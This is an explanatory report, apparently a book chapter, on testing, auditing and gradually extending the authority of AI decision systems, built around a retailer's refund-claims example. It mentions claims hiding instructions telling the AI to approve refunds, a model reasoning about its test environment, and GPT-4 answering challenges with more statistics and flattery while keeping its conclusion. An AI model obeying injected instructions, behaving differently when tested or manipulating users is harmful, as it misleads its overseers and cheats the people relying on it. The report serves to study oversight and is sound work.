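The retailer also needs results for each type of claim. For example, 160 of the 1,600 test claims might concern damaged goods, and the AI might get 16 of these wrong and 12 of the other 1,440. With 28 errors in total, it would pass easily, but its error rate on damaged goods would be 10% (95% confidence interval about 6% to 16%). The retailer could leave damaged goods to the clerks and use the AI for the rest. To show that the AI meets the 3% limit on damaged goods alone, the retailer would need to test it on about 1,600 such claims.

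An organisation should choose which groups to compare before looking at the results. If it compares 20 groups, and each comparison independently has a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't real, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one such difference.

A random sample will contain few of the strangest claims, so the retailer needs a separate set of hard ones. These might include claims with blurred photographs, or with a customer's message that hides an instruction to the AI to approve the refund. For medical imaging, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for tests with scans badly distorted by metal and with anatomy unlike anything in the training data. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining automatically generated attacks, which cover many variations, with human attackers, who can probe particular weaknesses in more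 depth.

Because these cases were chosen for their difficulty, the AI's error rate on them is a poor guide to its ordinary performance. The retailer uses them to learn how the AI fails. An AI that passes a blurred photograph to a clerk is behaving sensibly, but one that obeys instructions in customers' messages is unsafe to use however low its average error rate, because customers will soon discover that they can instruct it.

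### Work without an answer key

To test an AI on open-ended work such as research, an organisation needs experts who can tell whether its reasoning is sound. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished AI research papers to AI agents, which are models that use a computer to carry out long tasks on their own. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

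The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce their results. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. An automatic test that checked only whether the code ran and reproduced the results would probably have passed them.

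The experts objected mainly to the agents' judgment. Both agents relied on artificial data or small sets of hand-picked examples, and drew conclusions the evidence didn't support. One tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal workings, failed, and concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections. But the AI reviews mixed fatal flaws with minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. One AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether this showed good judgment, because both papers were bad and a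 reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

The experiment covered only two questions. The graders may have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The team reran one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures. It plans further tests with newer models.

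Blind review would avoid these biases, but blind reviewers can disagree with each other. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. An organisation testing an AI on reports or analyses could probably do better than either approach by mixing the AI's work with its own staff's, hiding who wrote what, and having experts who haven't worked on the question themselves judge all of it.

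### The shadow run

Past cases can't reproduce everything about live work, so the last stage before launch is a shadow run. The AI decides real claims as they arrive, and the clerks also decide them as usual. The clerks don't see the AI's decisions, and nobody acts on them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this stage after stress tests and tests on unseen cases, and before any limited release. If the AI can take actions, such as issuing refunds or emailing customers, the retailer has to block those actions during the run.

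Hospitals often call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUROC was 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so guessing would give 0.50.

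From August to December 2020, the researchers ran the model on new patients without showing its predictions to the clinical team. The AUROC fell to 0.50. The model flagged every kidney as obstructed, including all 387 that weren't. If doctors had followed it, they might have sent many infants for painful and unnecessary tests.

The main cause of the lower AUROC was the image file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, because the new ones were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. They then retrained the model with the new data included and tested it on another 202 patients, where the AUROC was at least 0.91. They needed these extra patients for an independent test because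 they had already used the first group to repair the model.

The results by subgroup show how easily a small sample can mislead. In the final test, the model found all six obstructed kidneys in girls, and the reported confidence interval for this 100% detection rate ran from 100% to 100%. Six cases are too few for the rule of three, but the exact calculation behind it shows that the model could miss 39% of obstructed kidneys in girls and still have a 5% chance of finding all six.

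Shadow runs can expose faults in other kinds of software too. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an automatic checker that looked for made-up content in an AI agent's output. On its first day in shadow mode, it raised a false alarm over star ratings that were repetitive for a good reason. About ten sources used the same rating field, so the alarm would have come back every day. The developers fixed the problem that day, and the checker then ran for 26 days without an alarm. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because a checker that raised a false alarm every nine days or so could still go 26 days without one, and a checker that had stopped working would raise none at all.

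*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which proposes a 90-day plan for introducing AI agents in smaller companies, expects shadow runs to reveal missing data, needless referrals to staff and corrections that employees make without telling anyone. Such unreported corrections could matter to the retailer. If clerks regularly phone the courier when a delivery record looks odd, the AI will have worse evidence than they do, and a test on tidy past files might never show it.

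The retailer can draw a random 1,600 claims from a one-month run and have the same staff judge them blind. It can also find faults quickly by studying the claims where the AI and the clerk disagreed, but those claims can't give an overall error rate because they leave out every case where both were wrong. The AI should stay the same throughout the run. If the vendor updates it halfway through, the results will mix two systems. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* also calls for a locked model, and for a count of how often it is used on patients it wasn't built for.

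Organisations have little official guidance on testing AI before its decisions count, even in medicine. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review, led by the university's researchers, that found huge variation in how hospitals ran silent trials and no formal guidelines for them. Some of the trials used measures that weren't clinically useful. A vendor's statement that its product has been through a silent trial therefore means little unless the buyer knows what the vendor measured and how many cases the product judged.

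### What a passed test cannot show

A test result applies only to the kinds of claim in the test. A run in April includes no Christmas returns, and if the retailer starts selling phones in June, the run won't show how the AI judges a cracked screen. Customers may also behave differently after launch, when dishonest ones can learn which photographs get a refund and send more like them. They gain nothing by learning this during a shadow run, because a clerk still decides whether they get their money.

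The AI may also behave differently in a test. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. This matters more to developers of advanced models than to a retailer with a refund system, but it is another reason to make test claims look real.

A shadow run also can't show how staff will respond to the AI. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* notes that hiding an AI's output from radiologists eliminated the risk of automation bias during the evaluation. But this also meant the evaluation couldn't measure how much automation bias would occur once radiologists saw the output. In a randomised trial in Dane County, judges who saw a risk assessment changed some of their decisions without becoming more accurate, which a shadow run would have missed. An organisation that plans to show staff the AI's advice therefore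 needs a randomised trial like this one as well as a shadow run.

Even that trial may end before people come to depend on the system. During the shadow run, the retailer's clerks still examine every claim, so they know the refund policy well and notice when a courier's records stop making sense. A year after launch they may see only the claims that the AI hands back. They will have had less practice and the claims will be harder, so their error rate may no longer be the 4% that the retailer measured at the start.

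## Extending, auditing and withdrawing the AI's authority

An AI that has passed its tests can still fail on claims unlike any it was tested on. If a retailer hands over all 10,000 claims at once, it will discover these failures only after they have harmed customers. The retailer can limit the damage by extending the AI's authority in steps. It also needs a way to withdraw that authority, because the AI, the claims or the refund policy may change after launch.

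### A ladder of authority

The retailer could use four levels of authority, starting with the lowest.

| Level | What happens to a claim | Evidence for moving up | Reason to move down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | A clerk reads the AI's suggestion, decides the claim and issues any refund | In a randomised trial, clerks decide at least as accurately with the suggestions as without them | Clerks decide less accurately with the suggestions |
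| Act after approval | The AI prepares a decision, which takes effect when a clerk approves it | Staff judge 1,600 live decisions blind and find no more than 36 errors | The AI's error rate rises above 3% |
| Act with sampled audits | The AI's decisions take effect at once, and staff check a random share | Six months of audits show an error rate below 3% and no serious failures | The error rate rises above 3%, or an audit finds a serious failure |
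| Act alone within limits | The AI decides claims worth up to $100, and staff audit a small sample afterwards | None, as this is the top level | As above, or the vendor changes the model |

The retailer should set the AI's level of authority separately for each type of claim, so the same AI might decide late deliveries alone and only make suggestions on damaged goods. For some decisions, the AI should have little authority however well it performs. LSI's *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025), an article from a London business school, suggests automation with spot checks where the possible harm is limited and reversible, and a human decision where the harm is serious, hard to remedy or ethically sensitive.

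A short record without errors is weak evidence for giving an AI more authority, though teams often cite one. Suppose an AI has decided 12 claims, all correctly. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, the 95% lower bound on its accuracy is only 78%. An AI that got one claim in ten wrong would still have a 28% chance of getting all 12 right.

The team may also check every week whether the AI now qualifies, which gives a poor AI many chances to pass by luck. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) allows extra sampling only under a plan set in advance or with a statistical method that stays valid when results are checked repeatedly. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops such a method. Its guarantees hold even if auditors choose cases as they go and stop whenever they like. A retailer without a statistician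 can fix the dates and sample sizes beforehand.

### Two published ladders

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, published by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes four levels of autonomy for AI agents. Every new agent starts on probation, whatever its test results, and can only read and list records. Supervised agents can also write to records, but a person approves high-risk actions. Trusted agents can execute and modify, with software flagging anomalies for review. Autonomous agents have full access, and staff audit their actions only afterwards.

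An agent's level depends on a score from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. Promotion is slow because the score must stay above the threshold for all 50 actions, but demotion is immediate if safety drops below its own minimum. An agent becomes trusted at 76 and loses that status at 71, so small changes in the score don't repeatedly change its level. Software outside the agent enforces the limits, so the agent can't gain permissions by ignoring its instructions.

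The weak point of averaging the scores is that only safety has a separate minimum, so high scores elsewhere can offset poor accuracy. An agent needs an overall score of 96 to become autonomous. If its other scores were perfect, it could qualify with an accuracy score of 84 and stay autonomous until accuracy fell to 64. If that score is the percentage of tasks done correctly, the agent could be getting more than a third of its work wrong. In practice its other scores would probably suffer too, but a retailer that used this design should give accuracy its own minimum. It should also use a longer record, because an agent could complete 50 actions without a mistake and still have an error rate of 5.8%. AWS offers its weights and levels as a starting template and gives no results from organisations that have used them.

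*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a similar ladder, with a separate level for each of an AI's skills. Demotion is automatic, but promotion needs a person's recorded authorisation as well as evidence. The main evidence is the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. This rate must be low, and lower than it was three review periods earlier. Under the second condition, an AI that needed no corrections from the start could never qualify, because its rate couldn't fall. A mediocre AI could also meet that condition through random variation.

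Weber and Taneja's ladder is also untested. Their pilot compared ways of producing answers, using 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, but didn't move an AI up or down the levels to check whether the rules put it at the right one. Another AI scored the results, and the paper reports no significance tests.

Both designs depend on how often people correct the AI. A low correction rate can mean that the AI is good or that the reviewer has stopped looking, as Weber and Taneja acknowledge. In the AWS design, the operators' rejection rate caps the agent's safety score, so rejecting 30% of proposed actions caps it at 70. An operator who approves everything leaves the cap at 100, which helps the agent towards promotion. LSI notes that a rising correction rate is also ambiguous, because the AI may be getting worse or the staff may not trust it. The retailer therefore needs audits that don't depend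 on how the clerks behave.

### Dodge's sampling plan

Factories had to decide how much to check long before AI. In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge published a plan for production lines, which Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes along with its many successors. Applied to an AI, it works as follows:

1. Staff check every output until they have found *i* correct ones in a row.
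2. They then check only a random fraction *f* of outputs.
3. As soon as they find an error, they go back to checking everything until they again have *i* correct outputs in a row.

Let *p* be the AI's error rate. Reaching *i* correct outputs in a row takes an average of *u* checks, where

*u* = (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁱ) / (*p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ)

During sampling, each output has a chance *fp* of being both wrong and in the sample, so sampling lasts for an average of *v* = 1/(*fp*) outputs. Staff check all of the *u* outputs and a fraction *f* of the *v* outputs. The share they check overall is (*u* + *fv*)/(*u* + *v*), which simplifies to

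*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ)

If reviewers catch and correct every error they see, uncorrected errors make up a share *p*(1 − *F*) of all outputs. The table shows the results for *i* = 100 and *f* = 1/10.

| AI's error rate | Average length of full checking | Average length of sampling | Share of outputs checked | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 130 outputs | 2,000 outputs | 15% | 0.42% |
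| 2% | 327 outputs | 500 outputs | 46% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 3,358 outputs | 200 outputs | 95% | 0.25% |

The fewest errors get through when the AI is worst, because it rarely gets 100 outputs right in a row, so staff correct nearly all its work. Few also get through when the AI is best, because it makes few. The most errors get through when the AI's error rate is about 2.1%, and then only 1.1% of outputs are uncorrected errors. A retailer can therefore limit the errors that reach customers without knowing how good the AI is.

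If the retailer only wants to keep uncorrected errors below 3%, it can lower *i* to 40, which would limit them to about 2.7% at most. With an AI that gets 2% of claims wrong, staff would check 20% of claims instead of 46%, and 1.6% would end up wrong.

The plan is a poor test of the AI. Under the rule of three, 100 correct outputs in a row show only that the error rate is probably below 3%, and even a bad AI will eventually produce such a run if it has unlimited attempts. The retailer should treat a return to sampling as a change in how much it checks, and still require a proper test before promoting the AI.

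The figures also assume that reviewers never miss an error. If they caught only 60% of errors, like the careful reviewer in the earlier example, an AI with a 5% error rate would let through 2.9% instead of 0.25%.

The formulas also assume a constant error rate. In *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, Lieberman (1953) proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but a different one. According to Hryniewicz, it is (1 − *f*)/(1 + *if*), or 8.2% for this plan. Errors would reach this limit only if the AI got everything right during full checking and everything wrong during sampling. Staff would check 100 correct outputs, then let through nine wrong ones on average before catching the tenth, so about 8% of the 110 outputs would be undetected errors. Critics call this unrealistic because it takes an "evil demon" who knows when the inspectors have relaxed. Refund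 customers can't usually tell how closely the retailer is checking, though a dishonest member of staff might.

A sudden change is more likely than a demon. Suppose the AI's error rate jumps to 5% during sampling. Staff will find the first error after 200 claims on average, and have a 95% chance of finding one within about 600, which the retailer handles in less than two days. These figures assume that staff check each sampled claim immediately, as a factory inspector checks items as they pass. If the sample sits unread for a week, the AI will decide another 2,300 claims before anyone reacts.

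### When to switch

Hryniewicz thinks the plan's weakest point is the return to full checking after a single error, because frequent switches are hard to organise. The retailer decides about 330 claims a day, so one error would raise daily checks from 33 to 330. Few managers have enough spare reviewers for that, and the rest will be tempted to ignore the rule.

In 1951 Dodge and a colleague proposed a more lenient version, in which staff return to full checking only if they find another error soon after the first, usually within the next *i* outputs they check. With *i* at 100 and *f* at 1/10, staff would check 31% of the outputs of an AI with a 2% error rate, instead of 46%, and 1.4% of all outputs would be uncorrected errors, instead of 1.1%. This version reacts more slowly if the AI suddenly gets worse, so a third version adds a check of the next four outputs after any error. Other versions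 have several sampling rates, and staff check a smaller share of outputs as the good record gets longer, much like the top two levels of the retailer's ladder.

The ISO 2859 series of international standards covers goods that arrive in batches. Under its switching rules, inspectors apply a stricter standard after several bad batches and may take smaller samples after a long run of good ones. If quality doesn't recover under the stricter standard, inspection stops until the supplier has fixed the problem. Because these rules respond to a pattern across batches, they are less disruptive but slower than Dodge's plan, which responds to a single bad item. They could suit an AI that processes claims in overnight batches.

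The stopping rule is worth borrowing in any case. Without it, Dodge's plan would let staff keep correcting a bad AI indefinitely while the organisation still described the work as automated. The retailer could suspend the AI if staff check 2,000 claims in a row without finding a run of 100 correct ones. An AI with a 2% error rate would almost never reach that limit, but one with a 5% rate would reach it more than half the time.

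### Random audits and flagged cases

Many systems send people only the cases that the AI marks as uncertain. This finds errors efficiently, but it is a bad way to estimate how often the AI is wrong.

Suppose the AI makes 200 errors in the month's 10,000 claims. It marks 500 claims as uncertain, and staff review those and correct the 100 errors among them. Then the retailer starts selling phones, and the AI pays 200 invalid claims for cracked screens without marking them as uncertain. The staff still find 100 errors in the marked claims, so their review misses the change. A random sample of the other 9,500 claims would show the error rate among them rising from about 1% to over 3%.

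*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) is about whether to accept an AI's output or call an expert. It criticises earlier methods for leaving out systems that make many decisions over time and change as they do so. A rule that sends the right claims to a person in March may no longer do so in June. Random audits can reveal this because they don't depend on the AI's assessment of its own work.

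The retailer should use both targeted checks, for expensive claims, new products and anything the AI marks as uncertain, and random checks, to estimate the error rate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends a similar mix for laboratories that use AI to do research. Its auditors choose most targets themselves, but pick some at random or by sampling across departments, so that they can follow trends. The retailer has to keep the two sets of results separate. If staff found errors in 20% of the uncertain claims and 1% of the random ones, the combined error rate would depend mostly on how many of each they had checked.

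### Planted errors

An audit that finds no errors may mean that there were none, or that the auditor missed them. One way to tell is to plant outputs known to be wrong and count how many the auditor catches. Weber and Taneja recommend doing this periodically.

Auditors can also use the results to correct the measured error rate. Suppose they find 18 errors in 1,000 claims, a rate of 1.8%, well below the retailer's limit of 3%. They also catch 12 of 20 planted errors. If they catch 60% of real errors too, the 1,000 claims contained about 30 errors, and the AI is right at the limit. But 20 planted errors are too few for a precise correction. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 36% to 81%, so the true number of errors could be anywhere from 22 to 50, before allowing for chance in the audit itself.

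Whoever plants an error has to make sure it does no harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected the actions of Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programmers. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a normal request. Only the text changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time. The retailer could likewise show a clerk a false decision on a claim that a colleague had already settled, so that approving it would trigger no payment.

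Organisations can also plant cases to test the AI. The AWS design mixes a small share of artificial cases into an agent's live work and checks whether the agent uses the expected tools in the expected order. These cases don't count towards the agent's performance figures. They can give an early warning of a fault, but they don't test whether human reviewers are paying attention.

### Drift and changed models

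Drift is a change in the AI's performance after launch. How soon an organisation notices it depends on the number of random audits. If the retailer audits 1,000 claims a month, it should find about 20 errors when the AI's error rate is 2% and about 40 if the rate doubles. An alarm set at 30 errors would go off by mistake in about 2% of months and would detect a doubling within a month about 95% of the time. With only 200 audits a month, an alarm with the same false-alarm rate would detect the doubling within a month about 40% of the time.

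Signs that are easier to collect can appear earlier. LSI suggests tracking how often staff overrule the AI, how many cases go to review, what customers complain about and how often something nearly goes wrong. The retailer can also track the share of claims the AI pays. If it jumps from 70% to 85% in a week, someone should investigate before the monthly audit, though the cause may be innocent, such as a product recall.

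Weber and Taneja list three possible causes of an alarm, which call for different responses: the experts have changed how they work, the AI has got worse, or the standard for judging it has changed. The retailer can often tell which by having the AI decide a fixed set of old claims again and the judges mark those decisions again. If the AI now decides the claims differently, the model or its instructions have changed. If its decisions are the same but the judges mark more of them wrong, the policy or the judges have changed. If the decisions and the marks are both the same, the new claims are probably different from the old ones.

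A changed model has to qualify again because the evidence for trusting it came from a different system. In the AWS design, any change to an agent's instructions, configuration or tools requires new tests before release. These include attempts to trick the agent, and a single unauthorised use of a tool in any of them blocks the new version. The retailer should apply the same rule when the vendor updates the underlying model, because a model that is better on average can still be worse at reading courier records.

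*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* sets out three possible results for a new version: it passes every condition, it fails at least one, or there is too little evidence to decide. The old version stays in use unless the new one passes. The paper still recommends recording failures and inconclusive results separately, because a version that failed needs more work and one that lacked evidence may only need a larger test.

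The retailer can do most of this testing cheaply by running the new version on the 1,600 claims its staff have already judged. Those judgments must still match the current refund policy. The retailer should also keep some fresh claims for a final test, because repeatedly adjusting the instructions until the AI does well on the same 1,600 claims may barely improve its performance on others.

If the new version fails and the vendor has withdrawn the old one, the only fallback is people. To withdraw the AI's authority, the retailer therefore needs clerks who still know the policy and have time to apply it. It could keep them in practice by having them decide a random 5% of claims without seeing the AI's decision.

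### One AI checking another

A second AI can check every claim for a fraction of the cost of a person. It is tempting to assume that if each AI misses 20% of errors, the two together will miss only 4%. But that is true only if their misses are independent. If each misses a share *m* of errors and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%. The second AI still lowers the figure from 20% to 12%, but it removes only two-fifths of the remaining errors instead of four-fifths.

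Real models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random guessing. On the larger one they did so 42% of the time, against 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. An organisation that buys a more accurate model to check its AI may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

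These percentages describe which wrong answer the models chose, and can't replace *r* in the formula. A refund claim has only two possible answers, pay or refuse, so two AIs that are both wrong always agree. As in the shadow run, reviewing only the disagreements would miss those claims. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model to mark another's answers. The marker gave credit for wrong answers that it would also have given, so weaker models looked more accurate than they were.

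Using a different kind of AI may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared large language models with specialised decision models at grading work against written criteria. The two kinds tended to make the same errors, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes. The study covered only two decision models, and its data couldn't separate the possible causes, which included similar training and a tendency to read the criteria too literally.

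*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model makes a better reviewer. A single model wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and each contained five planted errors. Two fresh reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%, which still left more than four in ten undetected. The mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. A small, cheap outside model was no better than the original model at checking the original model's work. The study is small and has a single author.

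Anthropic presents the strongest case for an AI checker. It gave its automatic check the same dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. The check blocked 89.0% of them, and the testers blocked 13.6%. The check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the check had allowed. Adding the people to the check would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%. A human reviewer who approves nearly everything adds almost no protection, so a person isn't necessarily the safer choice.

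However, Anthropic sells the product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The test also used commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, and an AI checker may do much worse on the subtle errors that another AI makes naturally. The comparison gives only the catch rate, and a buyer also needs to know how often the checker stops harmless actions.

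The retailer can test a checker on its own claims from the shadow run and the audits, where the AI's real mistakes are already recorded, and count how many of those mistakes the checker misses and how many correct decisions it rejects. It should give the checker the order record and the photographs as well as the first AI's summary, because neither a person nor an AI can find errors of omission from the summary alone. The checker can drift too, so some of the random audits should cover claims it has approved.

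### Authority that grows without a decision

An AI can gain authority without anyone deciding to grant it. LSI describes a recruitment team that starts using an AI to rank candidates for convenience. Over time, the shortlists match the AI's ranking and hiring managers stop questioning the order. In another example, a procurement team accepts automated risk scores for suppliers and rarely grants exceptions because human review is slow. Officially, the AI still only gives advice. These examples are illustrations, not measured cases.

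The retailer could detect it using the 5% of claims that clerks decide without seeing the AI's suggestion. Suppose clerks agree with the AI on 99% of claims when they see the suggestion and on 93% when they don't. The suggestion is then changing about six decisions in every hundred, so the AI has more authority than the word "suggest" implies. That may be good or bad, depending on whether the changed decisions are more accurate.

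Data from AI coding tools show how users extend an agent's authority themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, which at the time asked the user to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.)

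Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by stepping in when something goes wrong rather than approving each step. That is plausible, but the data only partly support it. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting, so interruptions would rise with automatic approval even if people were watching no more closely. Many interruptions also had little to do with errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. None of the figures show how many harmful actions the users caught.

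Later data show that permissions accumulate in users' settings. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without approval. For 5% of users the rule covered every command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad in practice. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A rule stays in force until somebody removes it, even if a programmer added it for a single afternoon's work.

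Vendors can extend an AI's authority too. In August 2026 Anthropic made its automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, replacing the user's approval of each action. Users and administrators who had already set a different option kept it. Anthropic's experiment suggests that the change made many users safer, but if a company had never chosen a setting, its AI could move up one level on the ladder without the company testing anything. To catch changes like this, an organisation can compare each month what the AI is able to do with what someone has authorised, and remove any permission that nobody can account for.

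## Why reviewers approve wrong outputs, and what helps them catch errors

Audits, sampling plans and approval steps protect the retailer's customers only if reviewers notice when the AI is wrong. Experiments suggest they often don't. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Reviewers miss errors for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not help with another. A forced pause might help a clerk who has stopped reading, but not one who carefully reads a summary that omits the crucial fact.

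### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias predates chatbots. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases this led to unnecessary drugs.

People seem to resist chatbots less. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong one to others. People who consulted it accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so their catch rate was 20.2%. Their acceptance rate for right answers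 and their catch rate add up to 112.9%, not far above the 100% expected from someone who accepts answers at random.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of giving it part of the work and judging the result. But the 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have fallen for the tempting answers anyway. People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, so access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Having a chatbot also raised average confidence to 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of its answers were wrong.

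Professional training only partly protects reviewers from AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of doctors who had been trained to use AI and could ignore its advice. The trial enrolled 44 doctors, according to DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. Half received correct advice from ChatGPT on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The healthcare newsletter AI-Rx reports average scores of 84.9% and 73.3% respectively. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, their scores on the other three differed by about 23 percentage points.

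KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) describes the comparison group as unassisted, but those doctors had error-free advice. The gap between the groups therefore reflects both the harm of bad advice and the loss of good advice, so the trial can't show whether the misled doctors would have done better without AI.

### When errors are rare

A reviewer who seldom sees an error has little reason to expect one. If a clerk checks an AI's decisions on 33 claims a day and 1% of them are wrong, she will get a wrong decision about once every three days. On the other days, she could approve every decision without reading it and make no mistakes.

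In a 2022 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, professional recruiters who had help from a better AI put in less effort and judged job applications less accurately than those who had a worse one.

Fewer errors can get through even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them, if the AI makes fewer to begin with. If an AI gets 5% of claims wrong and a clerk catches 60% of the errors, 2% of claims end up wrong. If the AI gets 1% wrong and the clerk catches only 20% of the errors, 0.8% end up wrong. But if the better AI's error rate later rises to 5% and the clerk still catches only 20%, 4% of claims will end up wrong.

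The rarity of errors can't explain Shaw and Nave's result, because their chatbot was wrong about half the time. But in the first experiment, nobody told the participants which answers were wrong. A reviewer who misses an error counts it as a correct answer, so an AI that often fails can still seem reliable to her.

### Text that seems credible

A chatbot can also produce arguments for its answer as fast as a reviewer can question it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4, a model behind ChatGPT, to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts.

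When consultants questioned a recommendation, the model typically replied with more statistics to support it. If they persisted, the model added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept its conclusion. Asking a chatbot to justify its answer therefore doesn't verify the answer, because the justification comes from the same source. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat.

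The study is better evidence of how the model replied than of how often people gave in. Walsh doesn't say how many consultants ended up with a wrong answer, and the commentator Stephen Downes doubts that the task had a correct one. Downes also points out that the model dates from 2023. The number of participants is unclear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244, so the 72 may be only those who challenged the model.

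Polished text may make people less inclined to check it, even when nobody argues with the AI. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested CoSLR, an AI system that helps researchers find, summarise and report on published studies. The system stops at set points until the user confirms its work. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, rated from one to five how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Of these, 22 answered four or five, and 19 answered one or two.

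Islam and colleagues take this to mean that about a third of users would accept the summaries unchecked. They may be right, but the question measured trust, not reliance. No participant completed a literature review, and the researchers didn't record whether people checked anything or missed errors. They collected the answers for a general usability survey, analysed them afterwards, and describe this part of the work as exploratory. They also suggest that speed and fluency make people feel less need to check, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

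### Evidence that the AI selected

Some reviewers check only the evidence the AI shows them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an AI that answers questions about skin disease and cites medical texts. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the AI's answers and citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

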